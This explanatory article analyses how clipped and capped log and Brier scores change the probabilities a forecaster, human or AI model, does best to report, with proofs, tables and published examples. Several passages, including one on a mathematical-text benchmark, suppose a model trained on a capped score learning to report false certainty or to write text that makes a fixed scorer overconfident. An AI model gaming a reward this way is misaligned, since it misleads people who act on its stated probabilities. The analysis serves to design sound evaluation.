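# How clipped and truncated scoring rules distort the probabilities AI systems learn to report

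## What is a proper scoring rule, and why do people put limits on one?

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists developed much of the theory to check their own forecasts. Teachers use scoring rules to mark exams on which students give a probability for each answer, forecasting websites use them to rank users, and AI developers use them to grade language models' forecasts and to reward the models during training.

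Many of these rules limit the penalty for a single bad forecast. The limit is often harmless, but some limits change which stated probability earns the best average score. A person trying to maximise their score, or a model trained to do so, can then score better by reporting more certainty than the evidence supports.

### Belief, report and outcome

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. That 70% is her belief, p. The probability she states is her report, q, which can differ from p. The outcome, y, is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

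For an AI system, whose beliefs nobody can read off directly, "belief" can stand for the best estimate that its evidence supports. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, a method for training a language model to forecast events, take this line: their target is the probability of each outcome given the material the model has found and any notes it has carried over from earlier dates. (Readers who go to the paper should know that its letters run the other way, with q for the belief and p for the report.)

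An obvious way to score a forecaster is to give her the probability she put on what actually happened, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, she gets 0.7 points when it rains and 0.3 when it stays dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If she reports 100%, she gets 1 point when it rains and 0 otherwise, so she expects 0.7. Neyman (2024) gives a similar example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* with sun, cloud and rain, where an honest forecast scores 0.54 on average and a false claim that sunshine is certain scores 0.70. In any yes/no case, if she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected score is a straight line in q with slope 2p − 1, so she does best by reporting 100% when her belief is above 50% and 0% when it is below.

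A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the belief, no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the honest report is the only one with the best expected score. In symbols, write S(q, y) for the score and

S(q; p) = p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0)

for the score that someone with belief p expects from report q. The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(q; p) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definitions for forecasts of any kind, and trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952.

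A rule that is proper but not strictly proper may not reward honesty over other reports. For example, a rule that scores every forecast zero is proper, because honesty ties with everything else. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives a more realistic example, zero–one loss, which checks only whether the report fell on the correct side of 50%. Our forecaster with a 70% belief expects the same score whether she reports 99% or 70%. All reports above 50% form a flat region, a range of reports that receive the same score, so the rule gives her no reason to choose one of them over another. Some authors use the terms differently. Neyman, for instance, uses "proper" to mean strictly proper.

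Both definitions assume that the forecaster wants the highest expected score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, looks at forecasters who don't. Even under a strictly proper rule, someone who dislikes risk reports probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, and someone who enjoys risk reports probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. Bickel found the shift minor in many situations.

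### The log score and the Brier score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she reports a probability q of rain, she scores ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it stays dry. A perfect report scores 0 and every other score is negative, so people often flip the sign and call the result log loss, for which lower is better. Scores are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

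To see that the log score is strictly proper, take its expected value under the belief p,

L(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and differentiate with respect to the report:

L′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of the derivative depends only on p − q. The expected score rises while the report q is below the belief p and falls once q is above p, so it peaks only at q = p. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, proves this with the same derivative.

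*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) excludes reports of exactly 0 or 1, but the result also holds there under the usual convention that 0 × ln 0 = 0. Anyone whose belief is strictly between 0 and 1 has an expected score of minus infinity if they report 0% or 100%, so neither report can be optimal. Someone who is certain of rain and reports q has an expected score of ln q, which is highest at q = 1.

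The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between report and outcome, (q − y)², and lower is better. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is again the only best one. Dawid and Musio (2014) give the same split in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. Some papers, such as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the best report.

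The term (q − p)² is also the expected regret, which is the expected score a forecaster loses by reporting q when she believes p. Under the log score, the expected regret is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 90% loses 0.04 under the Brier score and about 0.15 nats under the log score. If she reports 100%, she loses 0.09 under the Brier score and an infinite amount under the log score.

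### Why the log score troubles designers

The two rules part company near certainty.

| Report | Log loss if right | Log loss if wrong | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

The forecasting website Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, and its *Scores FAQ* warns users about moving from 99% to 99.9%. A forecaster who does so gains about 0.009 nats if she is right and loses about 2.3 if she is wrong, so the move raises her expected score only if her belief is above roughly 99.6%. The loss has to be much larger than the gain to keep someone with a 99% belief from rounding up.

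A designer who fears infinite losses could switch to the Brier score, which never exceeds 1. One reason to keep the log score is that it suits someone who wants to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, as Neyman points out. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster reports 0.1%, her expected regret under the log score is about 0.014 nats, or 2% of the loss from a report of 50%. Under the Brier score, it is about 0.00008, or 0.03% of the corresponding loss, so detecting the error in a tournament would take a very large number of questions.

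Fairness is another reason to use the log score. With more than two possible answers, the log score is the only proper rule, up to a change of scale, that depends solely on the probability given to the correct answer. Under the Brier score, a student can give the correct answer more probability than a classmate does and still get a lower mark, which Bickel expects students to resent. So designers often keep the log score and put a limit on it.

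The most mundane reason for the limit is to prevent arithmetic errors. Programs usually compute log loss for both outcomes at once, as −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q). When the report is 100% and the event happens, the second term is 0 times minus infinity, which is undefined, so an exactly correct forecast can crash the calculation. This can happen even if nobody enters 100%, because a computer that stores about seven significant digits rounds 0.99999999 to 1.

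If a forecaster answers 999 questions superbly but gives 0% to something that happens on the thousandth, her average log loss is infinite, so a ranking by that average can't separate her from a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time. Large finite losses can also distort an average. A probability of 10⁻¹⁵ on the true outcome adds 34.5 nats to the total loss, about as much as fifty answers of 50%. Such reports are not rare among AI systems. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores the running confidence of AI agents as they work through a task, warns that these reports can be saturated, meaning that they bunch up near 0 or 1.

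Another argument for a limit is that the recorded outcome is sometimes wrong even when the forecast is fine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% in one set of automatically resolved questions.

Log loss can also let one example dominate a training update. A learning algorithm typically changes a model's parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss. For −ln q, that slope has size 1/q, which is 1,000 at a probability of 0.001 and grows without bound as the probability approaches 0. The documentation for *BCELoss*, the yes/no log loss in the widely used neural network library PyTorch, lists the infinite slope among its reasons for bounding the function. Developers who use a score as the reward for a language model also have to decide how to bound it.

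### Clipping the report and capping the penalty

People say "clipping" for two different operations. Both start from a floor, ε, the smallest probability the scorer recognises.

Clipping the report means moving the stated probability into the range from ε to 1 − ε and then scoring it as usual. With a floor of 0.01, the scorer turns every report above 99% into 99% and every report below 1% into 1%. In symbols, the scorer replaces q with

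q′ = max(ε, min(1 − ε, q))

and charges −ln q′ if the event happens and −ln(1 − q′) if it does not.

Capping the penalty means scoring the report as stated and replacing any loss beyond a limit with that limit. If r is the probability on what actually happened, the charge is

min(−ln r, −ln ε).

Raising r to at least ε before taking the logarithm has the same effect. It changes only the probability of the outcome that occurred, and only when that probability is below ε. The confusion starts here, because this step looks like clipping a probability.

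With a floor of 0.01, the losses in nats come out as follows.

| Report | Event happens? | No limit | Report clipped | Penalty capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | no | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 90% | yes | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 99.5% | no | 5.298 | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| 99.5% | yes | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 100% | no | infinite | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| 100% | yes | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |

A wrong report of 100% receives a loss of 4.6 nats whether the scorer clips the report or caps the penalty, so testing a scoring program only on its worst case would not distinguish the two. A correct report of 100% receives a loss of 0.01 nats under clipping and zero under capping. Above 99%, clipping makes both losses constant. Capping holds the loss for a wrong report constant while the loss for a correct one keeps shrinking, and this difference determines whether honest reporting remains an optimal policy.

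Both operations are in common use, and the vocabulary does not reliably distinguish them. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, a standard Python grading function, clips the report at both ends. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* does the same with a floor of 10⁻⁶, so the penalty never exceeds 13.8 nats. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from decision trees, also uses the word "clipped", but it clips only the probability of the true class, from below, at 10⁻¹⁵, which caps the penalty at 34.5 nats. PyTorch "clamps" the logarithm at −100, which caps the penalty at 100 nats. The optional log reward that Ye and colleagues describe puts a floor of 0.001 under the probability of the realised outcome, which caps the penalty at 6.9 nats.

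You can tell whether an implementation caps the penalty or clips the report by checking the penalty it gives to a correct report of 100%. The penalty is zero if the scorer caps it and slightly above zero if the scorer clips the report. In the second case it equals −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the floor, and for small floors this is almost exactly ε. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the two methods differ by a quadrillionth of a nat, too little to matter to any human forecaster. Floors of 0.001 or 0.01 are large enough to matter, since people and models often hold beliefs in that range.

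## Does log loss stay proper when the report is clipped?

Clipped log loss is still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper. A forecaster whose belief lies between the two limits minimizes her expected loss by reporting it exactly. If her belief lies beyond a limit, reporting it exactly is still optimal, but so is any other report beyond that limit. This applies to events with two outcomes; clipping raises further problems when there are three or more.

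### The proof

Take a forecaster who believes p and reports q. The scorer replaces q with q′, which lies between ε and 1 − ε, so her expected loss is

−p ln q′ − (1 − p) ln(1 − q′).

This is ordinary expected log loss with q′ in place of q, so it falls as q′ approaches p from either side. The forecaster can get any q′ in the range by choosing q, and she wants the one with the lowest expected loss.

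Suppose first that p lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε. Then the best q′ is p. The scorer produces that value only when the report is p, so the honest report is the only best one.

Suppose that p is above 1 − ε. The expected loss falls as q′ rises to the top of its range, so the best q′ is 1 − ε. The scorer replaces every report from 1 − ε to 1 with 1 − ε, so all of these reports, including the honest one, tie for best. By the same argument, all reports from 0 to ε tie for best when p is below ε. If p is exactly at a limit, the honest report also ties with every report beyond that limit.

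*Calibrate, Don't Curate* contains the central step as a lemma. If a forecaster may report only values within the range, her expected log loss is lowest when she reports her belief, or the nearest limit if her belief is outside the range. The lemma restricts what she can report, whereas clipping changes how her report is scored. Suppose she believes 99.95% and the upper limit is 99.9%. With the restriction, her single best report is 99.9%, so she cannot report her true belief. Clipping lets her report 99.95%, but she would get the same score by reporting 100%.

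With a floor of 0.01, the expected losses in nats are as follows.

| Report | Belief 95% | Belief 99.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.215 | 0.112 |
| 95% | 0.199 | 0.060 |
| 99% | 0.240 | 0.024 |
| 99.7% | 0.240 | 0.024 |
| 100% | 0.240 | 0.024 |

A forecaster who believes 95% raises their expected loss by about 0.04 nats if they claim certainty instead of reporting that belief. Claiming certainty doesn't raise the expected loss of a forecaster who believes 99.7%, although it would make that loss infinite without the clip. For either outcome, the score stays the same as the report moves between 99% and 100%, or between 0% and 1%.

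Clipping leaves the forecaster here indifferent between reporting her true belief and reporting false certainty, so even a slight outside consideration can decide what she reports. If her client slightly prefers confident forecasts, her best choice is to report 100%.

The flat regions can matter even though they cover little of the scale. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* clips its forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. On one benchmark, its combined panel of 174 AI judges reached an average log loss of 0.006 nats. A forecaster would get the same loss by putting 99.4% on the right answer every time, which is not far from the 99.9% limit.

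### Why the same argument covers the Brier score

The proof depends very little on the properties of logarithms. Suppose the scorer has a list of permitted reports, and replaces each belief a forecaster states with the permitted report that has the best expected score under that belief. Any scoring rule built this way is proper.

To see why, write a(q) for the permitted report that is best for someone who believes q. A forecaster who believes p and says so has the scorer use a(p), which is the best item on the list for her. If she states some other q, the scorer uses a(q), which is also on the list and so cannot be better for her than a(p). In symbols, with S as the expected score,

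S(a(p); p) ≥ S(a(q); p) for every q.

The Brier score also stays proper when the report is clipped before scoring. The expected score rises with the squared distance between the clipped report q′ and the probability p, so it is lowest at the permitted q′ nearest to p. The clipped Brier score has the same flat regions as clipped log loss.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove the result for clipped versions of any strictly proper yes/no rule, assuming that the expected loss is differentiable. Inside the range, the slope of the expected loss is unchanged. Outside, it is zero. (They also claim a unique best report for beliefs exactly at a limit, which is slightly too strong.)

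To keep log loss proper, the scorer has to replace each report with the permitted value that has the lowest expected loss under that report, which isn't always the nearest. Suppose a scorer accepts only 1% and 10% at the low end of the scale, and rounds each report to the nearer of the two before computing log loss. A report of 5% becomes 1%, but someone who believes 5% has an expected loss of 0.240 nats at 1% and only 0.215 at 10%. She does better by reporting 6%, which the scorer rounds up to 10%, so this rule is not proper. The Brier score would stay proper under the same rounding, because the nearer value always has the lower expected Brier loss.

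Clipping avoids the problem under log loss because, when a belief falls outside the permitted range, every permitted report lies on the same side of it, so the nearest one has the lowest expected loss. The principle does not cover capping the penalty, because a cap gives a report of 100% zero loss when right and a limited loss when wrong, and no permitted report has that combination under ordinary log loss.

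### A proper score as a sum of decisions

The ties matter to some of the people who use the forecasts. We can see which ones by writing proper scores in a different way, starting from a simple decision.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, a paper on combining probabilities, describe a system that must either send a possibly faulty answer for human review or release it. Releasing a faulty answer incurs a loss of 1, and a review incurs a loss of c, which is between 0 and 1. If the probability of a fault is q, releasing the answer has an expected loss of q, so the system should ask for a review when q is above c, the action threshold. With a 30% chance of a fault, it should ask for a review if c is 0.2 and release the answer if c is 0.4.

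Someone with perfect foresight would review exactly the faulty answers. Compared with her, a system that reviews a sound answer wastes c. A system that releases a faulty one wastes 1 − c, because it takes the loss of 1 but saves the cost of the review. So a person who acts on a report q at threshold c has the loss

L_c(q, y) = 1 − c if y = 1 and q < c,
L_c(q, y) = c if y = 0 and q ≥ c,

and zero otherwise. This loss is itself a proper scoring rule, by the principle above, with two permitted actions in place of the permitted reports. It is far from strictly proper, since only the side of c on which the report falls makes any difference. Zero–one loss is the case c = ½, multiplied by two.

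Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper yes/no rule is a weighted sum of these decision losses:

loss(q, y) = ∫ w(c) L_c(q, y) dc, with c running from 0 to 1,

where the weight w(c) is never negative. (A constant that depends only on the outcome may come on top.) *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to a paper from 1966, which Flores and colleagues identify as the work of Shuford, Albert and Massengill. The weight describes how much each action threshold counts in the score.

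For log loss, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is easy to check. If the event happens, the report leads to a mistake at every threshold above q, and each mistake costs 1 − c. The total is

∫ (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ dc/c = −ln q, with c running from q to 1.

If the event does not happen, the mistakes are at thresholds up to q, each carries a penalty of c, and the same calculation gives −ln(1 − q).

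The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. Integrating 2(1 − c) from q to 1 gives (1 − q)², and integrating 2c from 0 to q gives q². Some statements of this result omit the 2, including the main theorem of Flores and colleagues, although their proof produces it. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) correctly states that half the expected Brier score is the unweighted average over all thresholds. A constant factor doesn't change what a forecaster should report.

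Log loss and the Brier score treat extreme probabilities so differently because they weight thresholds differently. For log loss, the weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. Flores and colleagues point out that this weight is spread evenly over the log-odds of the threshold c, ln(c/(1 − c)). Thresholds between 0.1% and 1% together carry half as much weight as those between 1% and 50%. Under the Brier score, they carry less than 2% as much.

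### What clipping removes from the sum

When the event happens, clipped log loss is −ln q′, which splits into two parts:

−ln q′ = −ln(1 − ε) + ∫ dc/c, with c running from q′ to 1 − ε.

When the event does not happen, the loss splits in the same way:

−ln(1 − q′) = −ln(1 − ε) + ∫ dc/(1 − c), with c running from ε to q′.

The first part is the same in both lines and does not depend on the report. It is the small loss that even a correct report of 100% receives. The rest is the sum for ordinary log loss with every threshold outside the range left out. Clipping therefore sets the weight to zero below ε and above 1 − ε and leaves it alone in between. The clipped Brier score works the same way, with ε² as the constant. Flores and colleagues derive both results, subtracting the constant so that a perfect forecaster scores zero. (Their printed formula for log loss lacks its minus sign.)

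*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) suggests a way to picture the effect of clipping. Each decision loss depends only on whether the report is above or below its threshold. An evaluator who cannot see a classifier's probability can therefore estimate its score by choosing thresholds at random and asking whether the probability is above or below each one. Clipping at 1% and 99% is like never asking about thresholds outside that range, such as 0.2% or 99.5%.

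The weights also give the expected regret. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, her report leads to the wrong action only at thresholds between the two. At each such threshold c, the mistake costs |c − p| on average, so her expected regret is

∫ w(c) |c − p| dc, taken over the thresholds between p and q.

Clipping cuts this integral off at the limits, which also weakens the incentive to report honestly for some beliefs inside the range. Take a forecaster who believes 98% and reports 99.9%. Under ordinary log loss, her expected regret is 0.041 nats. With a floor of 0.01, the integral covers only the thresholds between 98% and 99%, and her expected regret falls to 0.004 nats. Her only best report is still 98%, but the penalty for exaggerating is about a tenth of what it was, and it stays at 0.004 nats even if she reports 100%.

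### The weak and strict conditions

The threshold weight also appears, with its sign reversed, in recent work on training language models to state their confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider a model that answers a question and reports a probability q that its answer is right. It receives a reward f(q) if the answer is right and g(q) if it is wrong. Their Theorem 1 sets three conditions:

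1. A single function h links the two rewards, so that f′(q) = (q − 1)h(q) and g′(q) = q h(q).
2. h(q) is never positive.
3. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make honest reporting optimal, and if h is negative everywhere, the honest report is the only optimal one. The third condition is meant to stop the model from deliberately answering wrongly and doesn't affect whether the rule is proper. Log loss on its own fails this third condition.

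This is because the expected reward has slope (q − p)h(q) when a model reports q and its chance of being right is p. Where h is negative, the expected reward rises until q reaches p and then falls. Where h is zero, the expected reward is flat. For log loss, h(q) is −1/(q(1 − q)), which is the negative of the threshold weight at c = q. The weak condition therefore requires that no threshold has negative weight, and the strict condition requires that every threshold has positive weight.

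Clipped log loss meets the weak condition but fails the strict one, because h is zero outside the range. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because Tan and colleagues assume that f and g have continuous slopes, and a clipped score has a corner at each limit. With a floor of 0.01, h jumps from about −101 to zero at the lower limit. The conclusion still holds because the expected reward is continuous and, on both sides of each corner, never falls as the report moves towards p.

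The strict condition is also slightly stronger than necessary. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, a rule is strictly proper if its weight is positive almost everywhere. A rule with zero weight at a single threshold is still strictly proper, because any two different reports have other thresholds between them. Clipping sets the weight to zero across whole intervals, so two reports can differ with no positively weighted threshold between them.

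Tan and colleagues note that without the strict condition, a model can state an inaccurate confidence and still receive the same reward. The theory does not determine which of the tied reports a trained model will learn to give.

### Decisions beyond the limits

A clipped score gives a forecaster no reason to be accurate for any decision whose threshold lies outside the clipping range. In the earlier example of a system that reviews or releases answers, if releasing a faulty answer costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the threshold for review is 0.1%. If a forecaster believes that an answer has a 0.5% chance of being faulty but reports 0%, the system releases it. The expected cost is that of five reviews, when a single review would have prevented the loss. If the scorer clips at 1%, the forecaster gets the same score as if she had reported 0.5%.

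Clipping can also leave overstatement unpenalized. Someone who believes the chance of a fault is 0.02% can report 0.9% without getting a worse score, and the system will then pay for a review that costs five times the expected loss it prevents.

A user could avoid being misled by reports below 1% by reading only the clipped report. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% or less does best with a report that the scorer turns into 1%, so the user can read a clipped report of 1% as "1% or less". That doesn't help if her decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 0.1%.

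How much clipping matters therefore depends on the floor and on how people use the forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* observes that decisions such as handing an AI agent's task over to a human depend on the stated probability itself, so ranking tasks correctly by risk is not enough. The paper proves that its score is strictly proper. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, the log version would lose that property for beliefs within one in a million of 0 or 1, but few handover decisions have thresholds that extreme. A floor of 0.01 would matter more for an agent that can delete a company's files, because people may want a human to take over at risks below 1%.

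Sometimes an evaluator leaves out thresholds on purpose. Flores and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug prescribed to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Guidelines recommend different risk thresholds for treatment, from 1.66% to 3%, but nobody proposes a threshold of 60%. The researchers compared four risk models, including one they had adjusted to focus on a 2% threshold. Over the full range, that model had the worst log loss, 0.193 against about 0.156 for the others. When they counted only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the lowest average loss, 0.0123 against 0.0153. A clinic that uses the model only to decide on tamoxifen should prefer it, even though its probabilities are worse elsewhere.

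In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) recommend a clipped log loss because they think the range of thresholds behind ordinary log loss is too broad to be useful in a clinic. They set the clipping limits using what clinicians know about how common a disease is and how serious each kind of error would be. A programmer who sets a floor of 0.01 to avoid taking the log of zero also decides which thresholds count, perhaps without knowing how people will use the forecasts.

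## What does a cap on the penalty reward?

A cap on the penalty rewards false certainty. For example, a forecaster may believe there is a 99.5% chance of rain and be scored by log loss with a floor of 0.01 on probabilities. If it stays dry, reports of 99.5% and 100% receive the same capped penalty. If it rains, 100% scores slightly better. She can therefore expect a better score from reporting 100% than from reporting what she believes.

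The same comparison works for any strictly proper yes/no rule. If a cap keeps the loss for a wrong report constant from some point up to 100%, anyone whose belief lies between that point and 100% expects a better score from reporting 100%. The capped rule is therefore not proper, even in the weak sense that allows ties. It also fails the first condition in the theorem of Tan and colleagues, because no single function h can link its two rewards. Above 99%, h would have to be zero because the reward for a wrong answer is flat, but negative because the reward for a right answer is rising.

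The cap also distorts some beliefs whose honest reports it never affects.

### Which beliefs the capped log score distorts

She thinks the outcome she favours has a chance δ of not happening, so her honest report is 1 − δ. Only that report or 100% can be best for her. Above 1 − ε, the loss for being wrong is constant and the loss for being right shrinks as the report rises, so 100% is the best report in that range. Below 1 − ε, the capped rule is the same as ordinary log loss, so the honest report is best if it lies there.

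A report of 100% has an expected loss of δ ln(1/ε). If δ is at least ε, the honest report has an expected loss of

H(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ),

which is called the entropy of δ. Certainty wins when δ ln(1/ε) < H(δ). Dividing both sides by δ gives

ln(1/ε) < ln(1/δ) − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ)/δ.

The last term, with its minus sign, is close to 1 when δ is small (at δ = 0.01 it is 0.995). The condition is then roughly ln(δ/ε) < 1, or δ < eε, where e is about 2.718. So she should claim certainty whenever her chance of being wrong is less than about 2.7 times the floor.

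With a floor of 0.01, the exact crossing point is δ = 0.0268, so 100% is the best report for every belief above about 97.3%. The expected losses in nats are as follows.

| Belief | Honest report | Report of 100% | Gain from claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1985 | 0.2303 | −0.0317 |
| 97% | 0.1347 | 0.1382 | −0.0034 |
| 98% | 0.0980 | 0.0921 | 0.0059 |
| 99% | 0.0560 | 0.0461 | 0.0099 |
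| 99.5% | 0.0280 | 0.0230 | 0.0050 |
| 99.9% | 0.0056 | 0.0046 | 0.0010 |

This threshold has been known for decades. *A computer program for administering and scoring confidence tests* (Rippey, 1986) describes a log score for exams that is truncated at 0.01 and 0.99. Citing a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, Rippey says the rule rewards honesty for probabilities between 0.027 and 0.973. Those limits apply when the penalty is capped. If the report were clipped instead, the limits for a yes/no question would widen to 0.01 and 0.99.

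The affected range depends heavily on the cap.

| Largest loss (nats) | Floor ε | 100% is the best report for beliefs above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 87.3% |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 97.3% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 98.2% |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 99.73% |
| 13.8 | 0.000001 | 99.9997% |

With a cap of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, every forecaster does best by reporting 0% or 100%, except one whose belief is exactly 50%, who does equally well by reporting 50%. PyTorch's cap of 100 nats affects only beliefs within about 10⁻⁴³ of certainty. In 1971, Winkler used a cap between these two, treating probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001 when imposing the log penalty, according to the blog Decision Science News.

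*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) caps the loss on each token (a short piece of text) at just 2 nats. It tests how well AI models can predict the hidden part of an equation in a physics or mathematics paper. The model under test writes a forecast of the missing text, and a second model, the scorer, uses that forecast to assign a probability to each token of the true equation. Ranard caps the loss because a few tokens with very large losses otherwise dominated the average. When a forecast matched the true equation for several tokens, the scorer gave more probability to the forecast's next token, so even a harmless difference, such as B + A where the true equation has A + B, could produce a very large loss.

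The cap reversed one of the benchmark's findings. Ranard compared each forecast with a control in which the scorer was given an equally long excerpt from the preceding text instead of the forecast. With one of the two scorers, forecasts from the small model GPT-5.4 nano did worse than the control by 0.05 to 0.09 nats per token when there was no cap, but better by 0.08 to 0.11 when the cap was 2 nats.

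A cap this low is defensible here because the scorer is fixed and receives no reward, so the cap can't train it to report false certainty. That would change if a developer trained a model on the capped score. If the next token could only be one of two symbols, a scorer that was 75% sure of one of them would get a better expected score by giving it 100%. A model rewarded for its forecasts could then increase its reward by writing text that made the scorer overconfident. Ranard did not train any model this way, but raises the possibility of using the score as a reward.

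### How much there is to gain

For a belief with δ of at least ε, the gain from claiming certainty is H(δ) − δ ln(1/ε). Its slope in δ is ln(ε(1 − δ)/δ), which is negative throughout this range, so the gain is largest at δ = ε. When δ is below ε, the honest report also reaches the cap if it is wrong. The penalties for being wrong then cancel, which leaves a gain of

−(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ).

This gain rises with δ until δ reaches ε, where it peaks at −(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). The simpler expression ln(1 + ε) is the maximum of the first formula over all δ, ignoring that the cap also protects some honest reports. The two maxima differ by about ε³/2, and both are slightly less than ε. With a floor of 0.01, each comes to 0.00995 nats.

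The formula for δ below ε also appears in the appendix to *AlphaBet*, where Ye and colleagues prove that their optional log reward, which has a floor of 0.001, is not proper. They take a belief that gives one outcome probability 1 − δ and the other δ, with δ below 0.001. The expected score for reporting 100% is higher than the expected score for the honest report by −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ).

This counterexample shows that the rule is improper, but it covers only beliefs above 99.9%, whereas the affected range starts at 99.73%. A forecaster who believes 99.8% gains about 0.0006 nats on average by reporting 100%, even though her honest report never reaches the cap. Ye and colleagues note that the capped and ordinary scores agree whenever the realised outcome received a probability of at least 0.001, but that the best report can still differ. This doesn't affect their main experiments, which use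 the uncapped Brier score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, also note that an influenza forecasting contest made the log score improper by truncating it at −10.

Rippey calls the deviation caused by truncation negligible, which is fair for a student's mark. The exam scores run from about 0 to 100 points per question, and a student could expect to gain at most about 0.2 points by exaggerating.

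A forecaster would not easily learn to exaggerate from experience, either. With a floor of 0.01, a forecaster who believes 98% and reports 100% gains 0.020 nats if she is right and loses an extra 0.693 if she is wrong. On average she gains 0.006 nats per question, but the standard deviation is 0.100. She would need about 280 independent questions of this kind before her expected total gain equalled one standard deviation of that total. A forecaster who believes 99% takes no such risk by reporting 100%, because both reports get the same score when she is wrong.

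A forecaster whose belief is 98% and who adjusts her reports in small steps could settle at 98% and never discover that 100% scores better. Her expected loss rises from 0.098 nats at the honest report to 0.102 at a report of 99%, then falls to 0.092 at 100%. For a forecaster whose belief is 99% or more, every step upwards improves the expected score.

A misreport that gains the forecaster little can still do significant harm to someone who relies on it. Suppose the earlier system, which either releases an answer or sends it for human review, now has a review threshold of 1%. If the forecaster believes the chance of a fault is 2.5% and the scorer caps her log loss with a floor of 0.01, she does best by reporting 0%, which gains her 0.002 nats. The system then releases the answer, at an expected cost of 2.5 reviews instead of one. If the scorer instead clipped her report at 1% and 99%, she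 would do best by reporting 2.5%.

A designer can choose a cap by first deciding which beliefs the system should report honestly. To keep honesty optimal for beliefs up to 99%, the cap must be at least 5.6 nats, which corresponds to a floor of about 0.0037 or lower.

### A cap on the Brier score

The Brier score already has a maximum of 1, but a designer might lower it to soften the penalty for confident mistakes. Suppose the largest loss is c. If a forecaster believes p and reports 100%, her expected loss is (1 − p)c. If she reports p and that report does not reach the cap, her expected loss is p(1 − p). Certainty wins when

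(1 − p)c < p(1 − p), or p > c.

The honest report's penalty reaches the cap only when p is above √c. In that case its expected loss is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)c, which is again more than (1 − p)c. So for any belief above c and below 100%, reporting 100% has a lower expected loss than reporting the belief itself. By symmetry, a belief below 1 − c is best reported as 0%.

A wrong report of 90% has a Brier loss of exactly 0.81, so a cap of c = 0.81 changes the score only for reports above 90% or below 10%. Yet it rewards exaggeration for every belief between 81% and 100%. A forecaster who believes 85% expects a loss of 0.1275 if she reports honestly. Without the cap, she would expect a loss of 0.15 from reporting 100%, so she would do better to report 85%. The cap lowers the expected loss from reporting 100% to 0.1215, which makes it the better choice.

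If c is 0.5 or less, the likelier outcome always has a probability of at least c, so the best report is 0% or 100%. The only exception is at c = 0.5, where someone with a belief of exactly 50% would score equally well in expectation by reporting 0%, 50% or 100%. The rule therefore elicits only which outcome the forecaster thinks is likelier, instead of a probability.

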